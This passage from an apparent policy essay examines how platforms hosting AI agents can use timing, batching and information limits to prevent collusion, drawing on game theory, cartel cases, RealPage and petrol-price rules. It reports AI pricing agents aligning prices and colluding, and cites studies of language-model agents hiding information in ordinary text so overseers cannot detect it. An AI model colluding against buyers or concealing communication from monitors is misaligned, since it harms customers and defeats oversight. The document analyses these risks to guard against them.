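The argument works only if the agents stay with the new format after reaching it. In an ordinary repeated game, threats can make players leave a good outcome. For example, A might abandon the new format because it expects B to punish it for staying. But B gets the same payoff as A, so the punishment would hurt B just as much. B would carry it out only if it feared an even worse punishment for refusing, and A would carry out that worse punishment only if it feared a still worse one. Each threat needs a loss larger than the last by at least a fixed amount, so the chain can't continue forever, because payoffs have a lower limit.

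Lagunoff and Matsui extend the result to any finite number of players and to Poisson clocks, as long as no two players can move at the same moment. A platform that wants its agents to adopt a better standard could therefore stagger their opportunities to switch and let each agent see what the others currently use. The same combination also lets current-price programs collude, because the theorem selects the outcome that is best for the players, regardless of its effect on outsiders.

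The result does not hold when players' interests conflict, because punishing another player no longer hurts the punisher as much as the player being punished. Lagunoff and Matsui point to a theorem by Dutta showing that once the players' payoffs differ enough, patient players who take turns can again sustain many outcomes, including bad ones. Agents rationing queries to a shared database have payoffs that differ in this way, so staggering their decisions would not by itself make them hold back.

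In some conflicts, staggered moves select a single outcome, but it may be the one the stronger player prefers. *Asynchronous Choice in Battle of the Sexes Games* (Ambrus and Ishii, 2011) studies players that want to coordinate but disagree about how. In the paper's example, adapted here to a choice between two protocols, A prefers protocol 1 and B prefers protocol 2. Each cell gives A's payoff first.

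| | B uses protocol 1 | B uses protocol 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses protocol 1** | 4, 2 | 1, −4 |
| **A uses protocol 2** | −2, 3 | 2, 4 |

Each agent can switch protocols at random times, on average once per unit of time, and the discount rate is 1. If each insists on its own favourite protocol, A gets 1 and B loses 4. Even if A gave in at its first opportunity, B would average only 0 by holding out, compared with 2 by giving in immediately. B therefore gives in, A knows this and holds out, and both end up using protocol 1 whichever protocols they started with.

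This works only when agents are moderately patient. Very impatient agents stay with whichever protocol they already share. Very patient agents can each hold out, so they may end up using either protocol.

The platform's choice of timing can also affect which agent gets the outcome it prefers. Calcagno, Kamada and colleagues find that in two-player games of this kind, the outcome depends on the payoffs and on how often each player gets a chance to revise its choice. A rate limit that applies to only some agents could therefore favour one side in a dispute, even if the platform introduced it only to reduce traffic.

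### Spreading out requests

Synchrony is a risk to stability because many agents may use a shared service at once. Suppose 10,000 agents each need a service once every ten minutes, and the service can handle 100 requests a second. The average load is about 17 requests a second, but if all the agents send their requests at the same moment, the service takes 100 seconds to process them.

Fixed retry times make this worse. If agents give up after 5 seconds and try again 30 seconds later, only 500 succeed in each round and the rest return together. The 20 rounds they need take more than 11 minutes, so the next scheduled burst arrives before the last request succeeds. If each agent instead picks a random moment within the ten minutes, the same number of requests causes no difficulty. Engineers call this random delay "jitter".

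Exponential backoff adjusts the delay to the load. After a failed request, an agent waits for a random time within a short window, and the window doubles after each further failure. If the first window is one second, the eighth is 128 seconds, which would be long enough to spread out even all 10,000 requests. Agents don't need to know how many others there are. The delay must be random as well as growing, because agents that doubled a fixed delay would keep colliding at longer and longer intervals.

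Independent agents can also become synchronised by accident. In their 1994 paper *The Synchronization of Periodic Routing Messages*, Sally Floyd and Van Jacobson studied the regular updates that routers, the devices that direct internet traffic, send each other. In their model, a router restarts its timer only after it has sent its own update and processed any that arrive meanwhile. Two routers whose timers run out close together therefore restart them together, and other routers can then become synchronised with them. The change from scattered to synchronised messages was abrupt, and adding a single router could be enough to cause it. Floyd and Jacobson recommended adding a large random component to the timers.

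AI agents could become synchronized in a similar way if each schedules its next action only after handling the others' messages. Agents built on the same model may also choose the same round times or retry delays, much as many of Anthropic's agents chose the same name for a code branch.

Waiting before retrying poses the same dilemma as rationing database queries, since an agent that retries immediately gets served sooner if the others wait. A platform therefore cannot rely on agents to choose their own delays. It can assign each agent a random retry time and reject requests that come too early.

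Random delays that protect a service are usually too short to prevent collusion. Suppose two memoryless programs set prices once a day, and the platform spreads the updates over ten seconds. When both try a high price again, one undercuts the other for at most ten seconds, and then both earn the high profit for the rest of the day. To break spontaneous coupling, the platform would have to spread the updates over a large part of the day.

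### Batches that end speed races

In financial markets, some economists recommend more synchrony. Most stock exchanges process orders one at a time in the order they arrive, so even a tiny speed advantage can decide who trades. Suppose a trading firm offers to sell a share at 100 when news arrives that makes it worth 101. The firm tries to cancel its offer, while others try to buy at 100 before it can. If it races against five equally fast firms, it loses five times out of six on average. To cover the cost, it offers everyone worse prices.

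Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim describe this problem in their 2015 paper *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*. They compared a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index, traded in Chicago, with a fund that tracks the same index, traded in New York. The two prices move together almost perfectly over minutes but not over milliseconds, and each gap gives the fastest trader a profit. The typical gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and only 7 in 2011, but it remained about as profitable. Investment in speed had therefore forced firms to be faster to win, without reducing the profit from winning by much.

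Their remedy is the frequent batch auction. The exchange collects orders for a short time, such as a tenth of a second, and then processes them together at a single price. A trader that is 100 microseconds faster than its rivals benefits only if the news arrives in the last 100 microseconds of a batch, which happens about one time in a thousand. If several traders want to buy the share that is now worth 101, they have to outbid each other, so the gain no longer goes to whoever arrives first. Exchanges already use single auctions to open and close the trading day, and often to resume trading after a halt.

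Matteo Aquilina, Eric Budish and Peter O'Neill measured these races in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, published in 2022. They used the London Stock Exchange's records of all messages, including failed attempts to trade or cancel, which ordinary trading data leave out. The shares of each of the largest companies had about one race per minute, typically lasting 5 to 10 millionths of a second. About a fifth of trading volume took place in races, and six firms accounted for more than 80 per cent of the wins and losses.

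The average race was worth about half the smallest possible price step, but the researchers estimated that the races were worth around $5 billion a year in total across stock markets worldwide. They also estimated that eliminating them would reduce investors' cost of trading by 17 per cent. Agents built on language models are generally far too slow to win these races against trading firms' existing systems, but a similar, slower race could develop among such agents on a platform that serves requests in order of arrival.

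### When a batch helps colluders

A batch auction makes agents act at the same moment, which memoryless programs need for spontaneous coupling. Conjeaud and colleagues point out that repeated auctions are naturally synchronous, whereas retail customers arrive continuously. Batches can also speed up learning. At ten batches a second, the million updates in their simulations would take about 28 hours, which weakens the objection that such programs learn too slowly.

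A similar conflict arises in online retail. Requiring sellers to set prices at the same times would remove the speed differences that raise prices in Brown and MacKay's model, but simultaneous updates would also support spontaneous coupling between learning programs. Having each seller update at independent random times would avoid this synchrony, but if sellers can see each other's current prices, each would again respond to a price that its rival cannot yet change.

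A platform can process orders in batches without having every agent change its order in each one. Suppose it runs ten batches a second but lets each seller revise its price at random times, on average once a minute. When one seller revises its price, the chance that a given rival does so in the same batch is about 1 in 600. An order still gains nothing by arriving earlier within a batch, and the sellers' price changes are almost independent.

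This compromise suits markets where a seller can safely keep its price for a minute. On a stock exchange, a firm that could not withdraw an outdated offer would lose money in the next batch, so the exchange would have to let it cancel at any time. Agents could then use cancellations to react to each other, which would weaken the effect of the random timing.

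## Restricting what agents can learn about each other

Agents can react to each other's cancellations or price changes only if they can see them, so a platform can restrict what agents learn about each other instead of changing when they move. To collude by threatening punishment, agents have to settle on a price, notice when one of them undercuts it, and punish that agent. The table shows which of these steps each restriction makes harder and how agents might get around the restriction.

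| Restriction | What it makes harder | Way around it |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding current prices and sales | Noticing a price cut | Inferring it from lost sales |
| Delaying reports | Punishing a cut before it has paid off | Waiting, if the agents are patient |
| Publishing only totals or averages | Noticing a cut and finding out who made it | Subtracting one's own figures, if there are only two sellers |
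| Removing names | Punishing the right agent | Punishing everyone, or recognising agents by their habits |
| Showing different agents different data | Punishing together | Exchanging what each has seen |
| Banning announcements of future prices | Settling on a price | Trying out a higher price for real |
| Limiting messages | Settling on a price and resolving disputes | Signalling through prices and other public output |

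Suppose five sellers hold a high price and one of them, C, secretly offers discounts. If the platform publishes only total sales and C's new customers all come from the other four, the total does not change, so it does not reveal the discounts. The other sellers notice only that their own sales have dropped.

Totals give no such protection when there are two sellers. Awaya and Krishna (2020), in *Information exchange in cartels*, note that antitrust authorities treat the exchange of individual firms' prices, costs or sales as anticompetitive, while the exchange of aggregate figures is legal. They add that Japan's competition authority did not let the titanium sponge industry share even totals, because each of its two firms could work out the other's figure.

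If the platform publishes C's discount without C's name, the others can still start a price war, but it hurts them as well as C. Removing names therefore matters most where colluders need to treat each other differently. Harrington and Skrzypacz found this need in markets where firms see each other's sales but not each other's prices.

Showing agents different data can make a punishment look like cheating. If A sees C's discount but B doesn't, and A cuts its own price in response, B may mistake the cut for cheating and punish A. The same confusion could break up useful cooperation, such as an understanding to ration database queries.

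Prices are hard to hide from sellers without also hiding them from buyers, since a seller's agent can pose as a customer. If buyers cannot compare prices, a seller gains fewer customers by cutting its price, so it has less reason to cut it. Public petrol price databases offer a test of this trade-off. Prices are easier to keep secret where each buyer gets a private quote, as in the market for ready-mixed concrete.

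### Published prices in the Danish concrete market

In October 1993, Denmark's competition authority decided to publish the prices that individual concrete producers actually charged. Producers posted list prices but gave customers confidential discounts averaging 25 to 31 per cent. The authority hoped that buyers would use the figures to shop around and push prices down.

Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997) report in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* that prices instead rose by 15 to 20 per cent within a year. The authority collected prices for two grades of concrete from 18 plants in three regions and published them about three months later. Between January and October 1994, the average price of the two grades rose by 19 per cent, while consumer prices rose by 1.9 per cent.

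The change was clearest around Aarhus, where Albaek and colleagues followed four plants supplying most of the local market. The authority published January's prices on 8 April and April's on 5 July. Between April and July, prices at these plants rose by 20 to 25 per cent. Early in the period, prices had varied by up to 30 per cent around the average, but by late 1995 they varied by only 2 to 4 per cent. Prices converged as the largest discounts disappeared. If better-informed buyers had brought prices closer together, they would have done so by forcing the expensive plants to charge less.

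A building boom probably does not explain the price rise. Concrete production grew by almost 20 per cent in 1994, but in 1987, when output was over 50 per cent higher than in 1994, producers had used only about 41 per cent of their production capacity and 62 per cent of their delivery capacity. The price of cement, the main ingredient, fell during the period. Concrete prices also rose much less in Copenhagen, where the published figures covered only half the plants, and in northern Jutland, where plants were too far apart to compete much. These regional differences are what one would expect if publication had helped competitors monitor each other.

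Still, the study had only seven rounds of prices and no figures from regions without publication for comparison. The authority refused to release its earlier data. It stopped publishing in December 1996, after concluding that actual prices had moved closer to list prices only because actual prices had risen. The study's data end before then, so they do not show whether prices fell again.

The episode also suggests that a moderate delay does little to prevent collusion. The same few producers faced each other for years, so figures three months old were recent enough to be useful. Delaying reports by a few weeks would probably do little on a platform whose sellers stay as long.

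### Announcements and sealed bids

Announcements of future prices help sellers earlier, before they have settled on a price. A seller can announce an increase for next month, wait to see whether its rivals announce the same, and withdraw it if they do not. It loses no customers because nobody has paid the higher price yet.

The European Commission was concerned that container shipping companies were signalling in this way. It responded by changing the rules for announcements instead of imposing fines, as Idowu and colleagues note. In 2016, fourteen carriers committed to stop announcing price increases as bare amounts or percentages. Any future price they announced had to include the main charges, take effect within 31 days, and bind the carrier as a maximum.

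Carriers could still charge less than the maximum, so announcing a high price committed them to little. The time limit may have been more important, since it left less time for announcements and replies. A platform for AI agents could go further and show a price only once customers can buy at it. An agent testing an increase would then lose sales until its rivals followed. But if rivals react within minutes, the agent loses few sales, so this rule works better when price changes are infrequent.

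In an open ascending auction, bidders can signal to each other through their bids and immediately outbid anyone who breaks a collusive understanding. Idowu and colleagues report that antitrust practitioners often recommend sealed bids for this reason, because a cartel member can then break the understanding and win the contract before the others notice. If the auctioneer publishes all the bids afterwards, however, the cartel can still punish that member in the next auction.

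### When cartels keep their own members in the dark

Some cartels have deliberately limited what their members know, even though colluders are usually thought to benefit from seeing as much as possible, as in the Danish case. At meetings of the Italian branch of the isostatic graphite cartel, members passed around a calculator and each secretly added its own sales. Each member learned the total, and so could work out its own market share but not the others'.

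Sugaya and Wolitzky (2018), in *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels*, explain why limiting what members know about each other can help a cartel. Better information makes cheating easier to detect and helps members set the most profitable collusive price, but it also shows each member where and when cheating would pay best. This last effect can outweigh the other two if the cartel has divided the market by region or customer group, with each firm staying out of the others' territory.

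A firm in such a cartel doesn't need to know what the others charge or sell, either to detect an intruder in its own territory or to set its own price. That information is useful mainly for invading the others' territories, because it shows where demand is strong and what price to undercut.

In one of their examples, each of ten firms can supply its home market at no cost and any other market at a cost of 1 per unit. Demand at price *p* is *s* − *p*, where *s* is 4 in the five strong markets and 3 in the five weak ones. Suppose each market has a 90 per cent chance of staying in the same state from one period to the next. Each firm then charges its monopoly price at home, which is 1.95 if the market was strong in the last period and 1.55 if it was weak.

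A firm that sees only its own results and total industry sales can infer demand in one neighbouring market, but not in the other eight. If it invades those eight, it does best by charging just under 1.55 in all of them, which earns about 1.07 per market. If it knows everyone's prices and sales, it can charge just under 1.95 in the strong markets and just under 1.55 in the weak ones, and earn an average of about 1.35 per market. To deter this more profitable invasion, the cartel's members must be more patient, with a discount factor of about 0.82, compared with 0.79 if they see only the total.

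With these numbers, secrecy matters only if the discount factor is between 0.79 and 0.82. Firms that reprice daily and discount only for interest have discount factors far above 0.82, so they could sustain the arrangement with or without secrecy. The argument is therefore more relevant when agents have short horizons or their arrangement could soon break down.

The result also depends on firms noticing every intrusion. When Sugaya and Wolitzky make intrusions harder to detect, the cartel can do best with an intermediate amount of information. In another example, firms need information about other markets to set their own prices, and more patient cartels benefit from sharing more of it.

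European cartel cases give the theory some support. The copper plumbing tube cartel, which protected its members' home markets, first circulated each firm's sales in a spreadsheet. From 1998, a statistical bureau collected the figures and returned only totals. Of the four cartels that relied heavily on such totals, three also divided the market, compared with ten of twenty others. This evidence is weak because there are few cases and because firms may have been more willing to report honestly if rivals would not see their figures.

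Bidding rings have kept similar secrets. Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner's *The Value of Privacy in Cartels* studies a ring that hid the planned winning bid from the members who were supposed to lose, whenever it feared one of them might cheat. A member that wanted to undercut the bid then had to guess how low to go, and might cheat and still lose the auction.

These cases suggest that a platform should consider how sellers might collude before deciding what to hide. If they all sell to the same customers, hiding individual prices and sales makes price cuts harder for rivals to detect. If they seem to have divided up regions or customers, publishing where demand is strong could tempt them to sell to each other's customers.

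### Intermediaries that share selectively

A company that supplies pricing software to competing sellers can control what they know, and it may earn more if they collude successfully. *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) studies an intermediary that knows current demand and chooses how much to tell the sellers about it.

Suppose two sellers with no costs have a discount factor of 0.55. Each period, demand at price *p* is equally likely to be 2 − *p* or 4 − *p*. The table shows the best the sellers can do by threatening to compete forever after any price cut.

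| What the sellers know | Price when demand is weak | Price when demand is strong | Average joint profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand in each period | 1.00 | 0.44 | 1.29 |
| Only the average | 1.50 | 1.50 | 2.25 |

If the sellers know that demand is strong, undercutting is so tempting that they can sustain only a low price. If they don't know, they are never that tempted and can charge 1.50 in every period. Keeping them uninformed therefore raises the price whether demand is weak or strong, which leaves buyers worse off in both cases.

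Sugaya and Wolitzky show that in their main model, the most profitable policy is for the intermediary to reveal the exact level of demand when it is below a cutoff, and otherwise to reveal only that it is above the cutoff. Prices then vary with demand below the cutoff and stay fixed at a high level above it. Sugaya and Wolitzky also show that this policy raises the collusive price at every level of demand compared with full disclosure.

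As with secrecy among cartel members, the effect depends on how patient the sellers are. In the example in the table, sellers with a discount factor above about 0.62 could charge the monopoly price in every period even if they knew demand exactly.

Sugaya and Wolitzky apply the model to RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. RealPage collected private data from its clients and from more than 50,000 phone calls a month to landlords, but did not share the detailed data with clients, citing antitrust risk. Sugaya and Wolitzky acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that RealPage withheld the data to stop clients from deviating from its recommendations.

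An empirical study by Calder-Wang and Kim fits parts of the model. Landlords that used such software charged much less than others during the financial crisis and slightly more in other years. Sugaya and Wolitzky read the results as showing a small or zero average effect over the whole period, so the study does not show that the software generally raised rents. But it also found that users' pricing looked more like landlords maximising their joint profit than each maximising its own.

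### The RealPage settlement and rules on the age of data

The US Justice Department and eight states sued RealPage in August 2024, and the department filed a proposed settlement in November 2025. According to the department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), the settlement prohibits RealPage's software from using competitively sensitive information to set rents. WSOC-TV reported that a federal judge in North Carolina has since approved the settlement.

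According to REBusinessOnline's *Justice Department, RealPage Settle Lawsuit Over Use of Revenue Management Software*, the settlement bars the software from using competitors' private data when it calculates a rent. RealPage may train its models on private data, but only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases. The models also may not estimate geographic effects for any area smaller than a state. Without this limit, a model could learn a neighbourhood's usual rent from last year's private data and use it in this year's recommendations.

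RealPage also agreed to stop collecting sensitive data through market surveys, to remove features that discouraged price cuts, and to work with a court-appointed monitor, according to MassLandlords' *RealPage, Greystar, Other Landlords Agree to Settlement in DOJ Antitrust Lawsuit*.

How old data must be before agents can see them depends on what the agents would use them for. Patient sellers could still punish a price cut they learned about a year late. But year-old data are much less useful for aligning recommendations, and the complaint against RealPage was mainly that it used rivals' current private data to do that.

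The restrictions apply to private data. Under a later Justice Department text, asking prices, concessions and availability are public if a landlord would give them to any prospective renter, and charging for access to information does not in itself make it private. In most online shops, the prices that agents react to are public in this sense. A platform that copied the settlement's data rules would therefore still let its sellers' agents watch each other's prices in real time.

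The same court has approved settlements with landlords that used the software. It approved the Justice Department's settlement with Greystar on 2 March 2026, as Fowler (2026) reports in *Judge OKs Greystar Deal In DOJ's RealPage Price-Fixing Suit*. In June, it entered a judgment requiring LivCor to pay $7 million to settle with nine states, according to MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026). The Colorado Attorney General's *LivCor Consent Judgment* (2026) defines competitively sensitive information in a way that can cover past as well as current data about a property, and data that become sensitive only when combined. Under such a definition, old or aggregated data are not automatically safe to share.

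Some states have also passed laws on shared pricing software. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, covers any pricing method that two or more parties use and that relies on competitors' data, public or private. It prohibits using such a method in a conspiracy to restrain trade, or coercing others to adopt its recommendations. New York's 2025 law applies only to rental housing, but it covers software that recommends rents by combining data from two or more owners, even if the data is historical.

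Neither law would easily apply to agents that collude by watching public prices, without sharing software or making an agreement. Wolitzky told MIT News that firms accused of collusion defend themselves in court by pointing out how little information they shared, but his research with Sugaya shows that a cartel may not need to share much.

### Feedback that makes bidders compete

For simple learning programs, more information can break up coordination. *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (Banchio and Skrzypacz, 2022) reports simulations of repeated auctions between two Q-learning programs. Each item was worth 1 to both programs, which could bid from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. They kept one estimate for each bid and had no memory of earlier auctions. Most experiments consisted of 1,000 simulations of a million auctions each.

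Both programs learned to bid 0.95, the competitive outcome, in a second-price auction, where the winner pays the loser's bid. In a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid, the seller's average revenue was only 0.24 per item.

The difference comes from how a winning program adjusts its bid. In a first-price auction, a winner saves money by lowering its bid to just above its rival's, which helps the two programs return to low bids together. In a second-price auction, lowering the bid saves nothing. When Banchio and Skrzypacz started both programs at a low bid of 0.40, bids rose to the competitive level in the second-price auction but stayed low in the first-price one.

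They then told each program after every first-price auction what bid it would have needed to win. The programs used this to calculate what every possible bid would have earned and updated all their estimates at once. In 500 simulations, bids rose close to the competitive level.

The extra information removes the outdated estimates that cause spontaneous coupling. If both programs move up from 0.30 to 0.40, a high old estimate for 0.30 would normally lead them to return to it. With feedback, each program calculates that 0.30 would have lost every auction since the move, and its estimate for that bid falls sharply.

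Google began giving advertisers this kind of feedback in 2019, when it switched its display advertising auctions from second-price to first-price. According to *Bidder Feedback in First-Price Auctions for Video Advertising* (2025), the feedback in such auctions is currently a single number in a message to the bidder.

The same number could help more sophisticated bidders collude. With only two bidders, the bid the loser would have needed to win reveals the winner's bid. An agent that remembers earlier auctions could use it to detect and punish a rival that broke a collusive understanding. The programs in the simulations could not do this, so the experiment does not show which effect would be stronger among agents with memory.

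A platform might keep most of the benefit by telling each agent, after a delay, what each possible bid would have earned on average over many auctions. A learning program could still correct its estimates, and a single deviation would be harder to spot. Patient agents might still detect repeated deviations, so a platform would need to test this on the agents it hosts.

### Hiding prices and blocking messages between language models

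The clearest numbers on hiding prices from language models come from experiments by Keppo and colleagues. Hiding past prices from one of two patient sellers cut the sellers' markup over the competitive price from about 22 to 7 per cent, although with GPT-5-mini the same restriction raised their profits.

In both experiments, one seller could still see its rival's prices, so the results do not show what happens when neither can. The identical opening prices in *Who Leads and Who Collects* suggest that sellers running on the same model tend to make the same choices anyway, in which case hiding prices from both may not be enough.

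Competing sellers may often use the same few models. *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026*, from France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together had more than 84 per cent of the global market for AI agents in May 2026. It also notes that agents partly or fully automating purchases were not yet available in France when it was published.

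Private messages make an explicit agreement easier, as Anthropic's pricing game showed. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal et al., 2025) also found that language-model sellers colluded more when they could talk to each other directly. But the sellers in Anthropic's game matched each other's prices even without a private channel, so blocking private messages does not by itself stop sellers from aligning their prices.

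Blocking or reading messages also doesn't guarantee that agents stop communicating. Idowu and colleagues cite studies in which language-model agents hid information in ordinary text so that an overseer could not detect it. Agents can also signal through prices, product descriptions and the timing of their actions, all of which a market needs. A platform can reduce what these signals convey by standardising listings, rounding prices or releasing updates in batches, although batches also help memoryless learning programs coordinate. The platform also has to monitor prices and profits, because message logs can look harmless even when agents are colluding.

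## Petrol price rules as a field test

Retail petrol is the closest thing to a field test of these rules. Every station sells nearly the same product, and anyone driving past can read the price. Economists can estimate retail margins from wholesale prices, without a model of demand. Several governments have limited how often stations change prices, set a common time for changes or published the prices, in different combinations.

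People set the prices in most of these cases, so the results show how a rule changes incentives but not how a particular AI agent would respond to it. German stations are a partial exception because some used the pricing software that Assad, Clark and colleagues studied.

### One price a day in Western Australia

Under Western Australia's FuelWatch scheme, which began in January 2001, each station tells the state government by 2 p.m. what it will charge the next day. That price takes effect at 6 a.m. and stays fixed for 24 hours. The government publishes the prices in the afternoon, after every station has committed to its price. The scheme limits how often stations can change prices, sets a common time for changes and makes every price public.

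A delay of one day is far too short to make patient sellers give up a collusive price. The common pricing time matters more, because it makes leading a price rise expensive. Without the rule, a firm could raise its price in the morning and withdraw the increase by lunchtime if its rivals didn't follow. Under FuelWatch, it has to keep the high price until the next day. In the two-seller market from the pricing experiments, a seller that charges 1.92 while its rival stays at 1.47 earns 0.12 instead of 0.22, so a day of leading alone would cost it almost half its profit for that day.

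Zhongmin Wang (2009), in *(Mixed) Strategy in Oligopoly Pricing*, studied petrol prices in Perth, the state capital, before and after the rule made pricing simultaneous. Prices followed Edgeworth cycles in both periods, with a sharp increase and then a series of small cuts. Under the rule, the pattern of which firm raised prices first fitted an equilibrium in which each large firm decides at random whether to lead.

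Economists have disputed what the rule did to average prices. In 2007, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission estimated that petrol in Perth had become about 1.9 cents a litre cheaper relative to eastern Australian cities without such a rule. The economist Don Harding criticised the commission's statistical work. Supermarket chains also expanded into petrol during those years, which may have affected Perth and the eastern cities differently. The federal government wanted to extend the scheme nationwide, but the Senate rejected the plan in 2008.

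The strongest evidence of coordination under FuelWatch comes from a later period. *Learning to Coordinate* (David Byrne and Nicolas de Roos, 2019) uses 15 years of prices from every station in Perth. Around 2010, BP, the dominant chain, began to follow a simple pattern of raising its prices on Thursdays and cutting them by two cents a litre a day in between. The other large chains took about three years to adopt the same pattern. Once they all raised their prices on the same day, no firm had to lose sales by going first. Competition weakened and retail margins rose.

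BP could teach its rivals this pattern through its prices alone. FuelWatch may have helped, since the common pricing time let all the firms raise prices on the same morning and the published prices showed each firm what the others had done. But the rule had been in force for about nine years by then, so it cannot by itself explain why margins rose when they did. Byrne and de Roos compare one market with its own past, so they cannot tell whether the firms would have coordinated without the rule. Prices also cycled in Sydney and Melbourne, which had no FuelWatch.

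The firms in Perth set one price a day and took three years, or about 1,100 pricing rounds, to settle on the pattern. For a platform, the number of rounds matters more than the number of years, because agents that reprice once a minute reach 1,100 rounds in about 18 hours. Frick's learning programs can need 50,000 rounds, far more than the firms did. An agent built on a language model might need as few as the firms, since it could recognise a weekly pattern from the price history much as a manager would.

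### Increases once a day in Austria

Since January 2011, Austria has let stations raise their prices only once a day, at noon, while allowing cuts at any time. A driver who sees a station's price in the afternoon can therefore count on paying no more there that evening. The rule also seems to favour competition, because it restricts only price increases, which hurt buyers.

If a station sets its noon price too high, it can cut the price within minutes, but if it sets the price too low, it cannot raise it until the next noon.

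Suppose a station's most profitable margin is 10 cents a litre at noon. In the evening it is 10 cents if demand is weak and 14 if demand is strong, and the two are equally likely. Without the rule, the station charges the most profitable margin each time. Under the rule, it can't raise its price in the evening, so it starts higher at noon. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, lost profit grows with the square of the distance from the most profitable margin, and the station does best on average with a noon margin of 11.3 cents. In the evening, it cuts to 10 cents if demand is weak and stays at 11.3 if demand is strong.

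Noon buyers then pay 1.3 cents more and evening buyers pay 1.3 cents less on average, so the average over the day does not change. Other forms of demand can be worse for buyers. In the two-period model of *Strategic Pricing and Consumer Welfare under One-Sided Price Regulation* (Denter, 2026), a limit of one increase a day never lowers the expected average price and can raise it. Denter leaves open how competition would affect this result. It could push the first price down or make the option of charging a high price later even more valuable.

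When sellers compete, the right to cut at any time also makes it almost free to lead a price rise. In the two-seller market, a seller that raises its price at noon and cuts it again five minutes later because its rival has not followed loses less than 0.2 per cent of a day's profit. Under FuelWatch, the same mistake would cost it almost half a day's profit. Under Austria's rule, every station also knows when the others will raise their prices, which Perth's chains took years to work out.

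*Austrian-style gasoline price regulation* (Obradovits, 2014) shows how the rule can hurt drivers even if it does not help stations. In the paper's model, two stations compete over two periods for customers who have to search for the lower price. When the rule applies, the stations shift their prices between the periods, but their total expected profit stays the same. Drivers are worse off overall because some of them wait for the cheaper period, which is inconvenient.

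The measured effects in Austria are small and uncertain. Becker, Pfeifer and Schweikert (2021) compared Austrian prices with a combination of prices in other countries, weighted to resemble Austria before the rule. They found some downward pressure on petrol prices and much less on diesel. In *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?*, a study of Germany's newer rule, Jung, Schildknecht and colleagues (2026) consider the Austrian evidence inconclusive.

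They also point out that Austria's public database shows only the cheaper half of the stations. To appear there, a station has to keep its price relatively low, which works against the incentive to set a high price at noon. Any comparison of Austria with a country that publishes every price has to allow for this difference.

### Germany's noon rule

A similar rule took effect in Germany on 1 April 2026. Two parliamentary groups had introduced the bill, the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Einführung eines Gesetzes zur Anpassung von Kraftstoffpreisen* (2026), on 17 March. It allowed stations to raise prices only at noon and to cut them at any time, set fines of up to €100,000, and required a government report after one year. The Bundestag, the lower house, passed the bill on 26 March and extended it to all petrol and diesel fuels (Bundesrat, *Gesetz zur Einführung eines Gesetzes zur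 Anpassung von Kraftstoffpreisen*, 2026).

German stations had been reporting every price change to a public database since 2013, so disclosure stayed the same and only the limit on increases was new. That makes the reform a cleaner test than FuelWatch, which introduced all its rules at once. But its timing was much worse for a test, because the war with Iran had begun on 28 February and sent fuel prices up sharply, Easter fell in the rule's first week, and the same package of laws made it easier for the authorities to act against excessive wholesale prices.

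Jung and colleagues used prices from about 15,000 stations for the two weeks before and the two weeks after the change. They defined the margin as the pre-tax pump price minus the wholesale price in the trading area around Amsterdam, Rotterdam and Antwerp. The rule applied to every station on the same day, leaving no unregulated stations for comparison, so they tested whether margins departed from their earlier level and trend when the rule took effect.

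Petrol margins rose by about 6 cents a litre, or about €3.50 on a 50-litre tank including value-added tax. When the estimate allows for holidays, the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 3 to 8 cents. Margins had varied by only about 2 cents in the two weeks before the rule. They rose by as much as 8 cents in the first week, and the increase then settled slightly below 6 cents.

For diesel, the estimate is 2.3 cents, with an interval from about −3 to 7 cents. Jung and colleagues found no significant effect, but the interval includes increases as large as the one for petrol. The war had caused diesel margins to swing by up to 20 cents before the rule. The researchers also suggest that diesel drivers respond more to prices than petrol drivers do, and that stations hesitated to cross the conspicuous threshold of €2.50 a litre.

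The rule changed the daily pattern as intended. Prices now peaked once a day, between noon and 4 p.m., instead of seven or eight times, and were lowest from about 7 a.m. until noon. Andreas Mundt, head of the federal cartel office, objected that the study had measured prices but not how much drivers bought at each price. AFP's *Kartellamt* (2026) reports that he thought many drivers might have benefited by buying when prices were low.

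The hourly estimates from Jung and colleagues allow a rough check. For petrol, they found effects of about −5 cents at 7 a.m. and +4 cents at noon, relative to midnight. The hourly deviations roughly cancel over the day, so the midnight effect should be close to the average increase of 6 cents. The margin at 7 a.m. would then be about one cent higher than it used to be at that hour, and the margin at noon about ten cents higher. A driver who had always bought early in the morning probably gained nothing. One who moved from an expensive hour to a cheap one may still have gained, so Mundt's objection stands until someone has data on quantities.

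Small and independent brands raised petrol margins by 6.5 to 7 cents, about 0.8 cents more than the largest chains. Jung and colleagues suggest that large chains raised theirs less because regulators watch them more closely. Margins rose in every group, which the incentive to start high would produce even without coordination, although this does not rule coordination out. An AI agent could learn to start high in the same way, without remembering what its rivals did or threatening to punish them.

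Jung and colleagues call their results preliminary, and four weeks of data from the middle of an oil crisis cannot show whether the effect lasted. Justus Haucap, who co-wrote the study, said in dpa-AFX's *Kritik an Spritpreisregel* (2026) that by September stations were changing prices about eight times a day, down from 22 before the rule. The motoring club ADAC reported a 17-cent gap between the day's highest and lowest diesel prices, wider than before the rule. Haucap added that some stations had changed their opening hours because they could no longer earn such large margins at night. Agents on a platform might likewise withdraw during the hours when a rule keeps their prices low.

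Stations also often broke the rule. The broadcaster SWR counted about 60,000 apparent violations in the first three weeks, excluding changes within five minutes of noon, as ZDFheute's *Kartellamt* reports. Most were increases at the wrong time, and only a few involved several increases in one day. The association of independent stations blamed slow internet connections, power cuts and tills that showed the wrong time, and said some operators still had to press a button at exactly noon. About a quarter of all stations broke the rule at least once, according to AFP, and most federal states had not yet named an authority to impose the fines. A platform that processes price changes itself would largely avoid this problem, because it can reject increases outside the permitted time.

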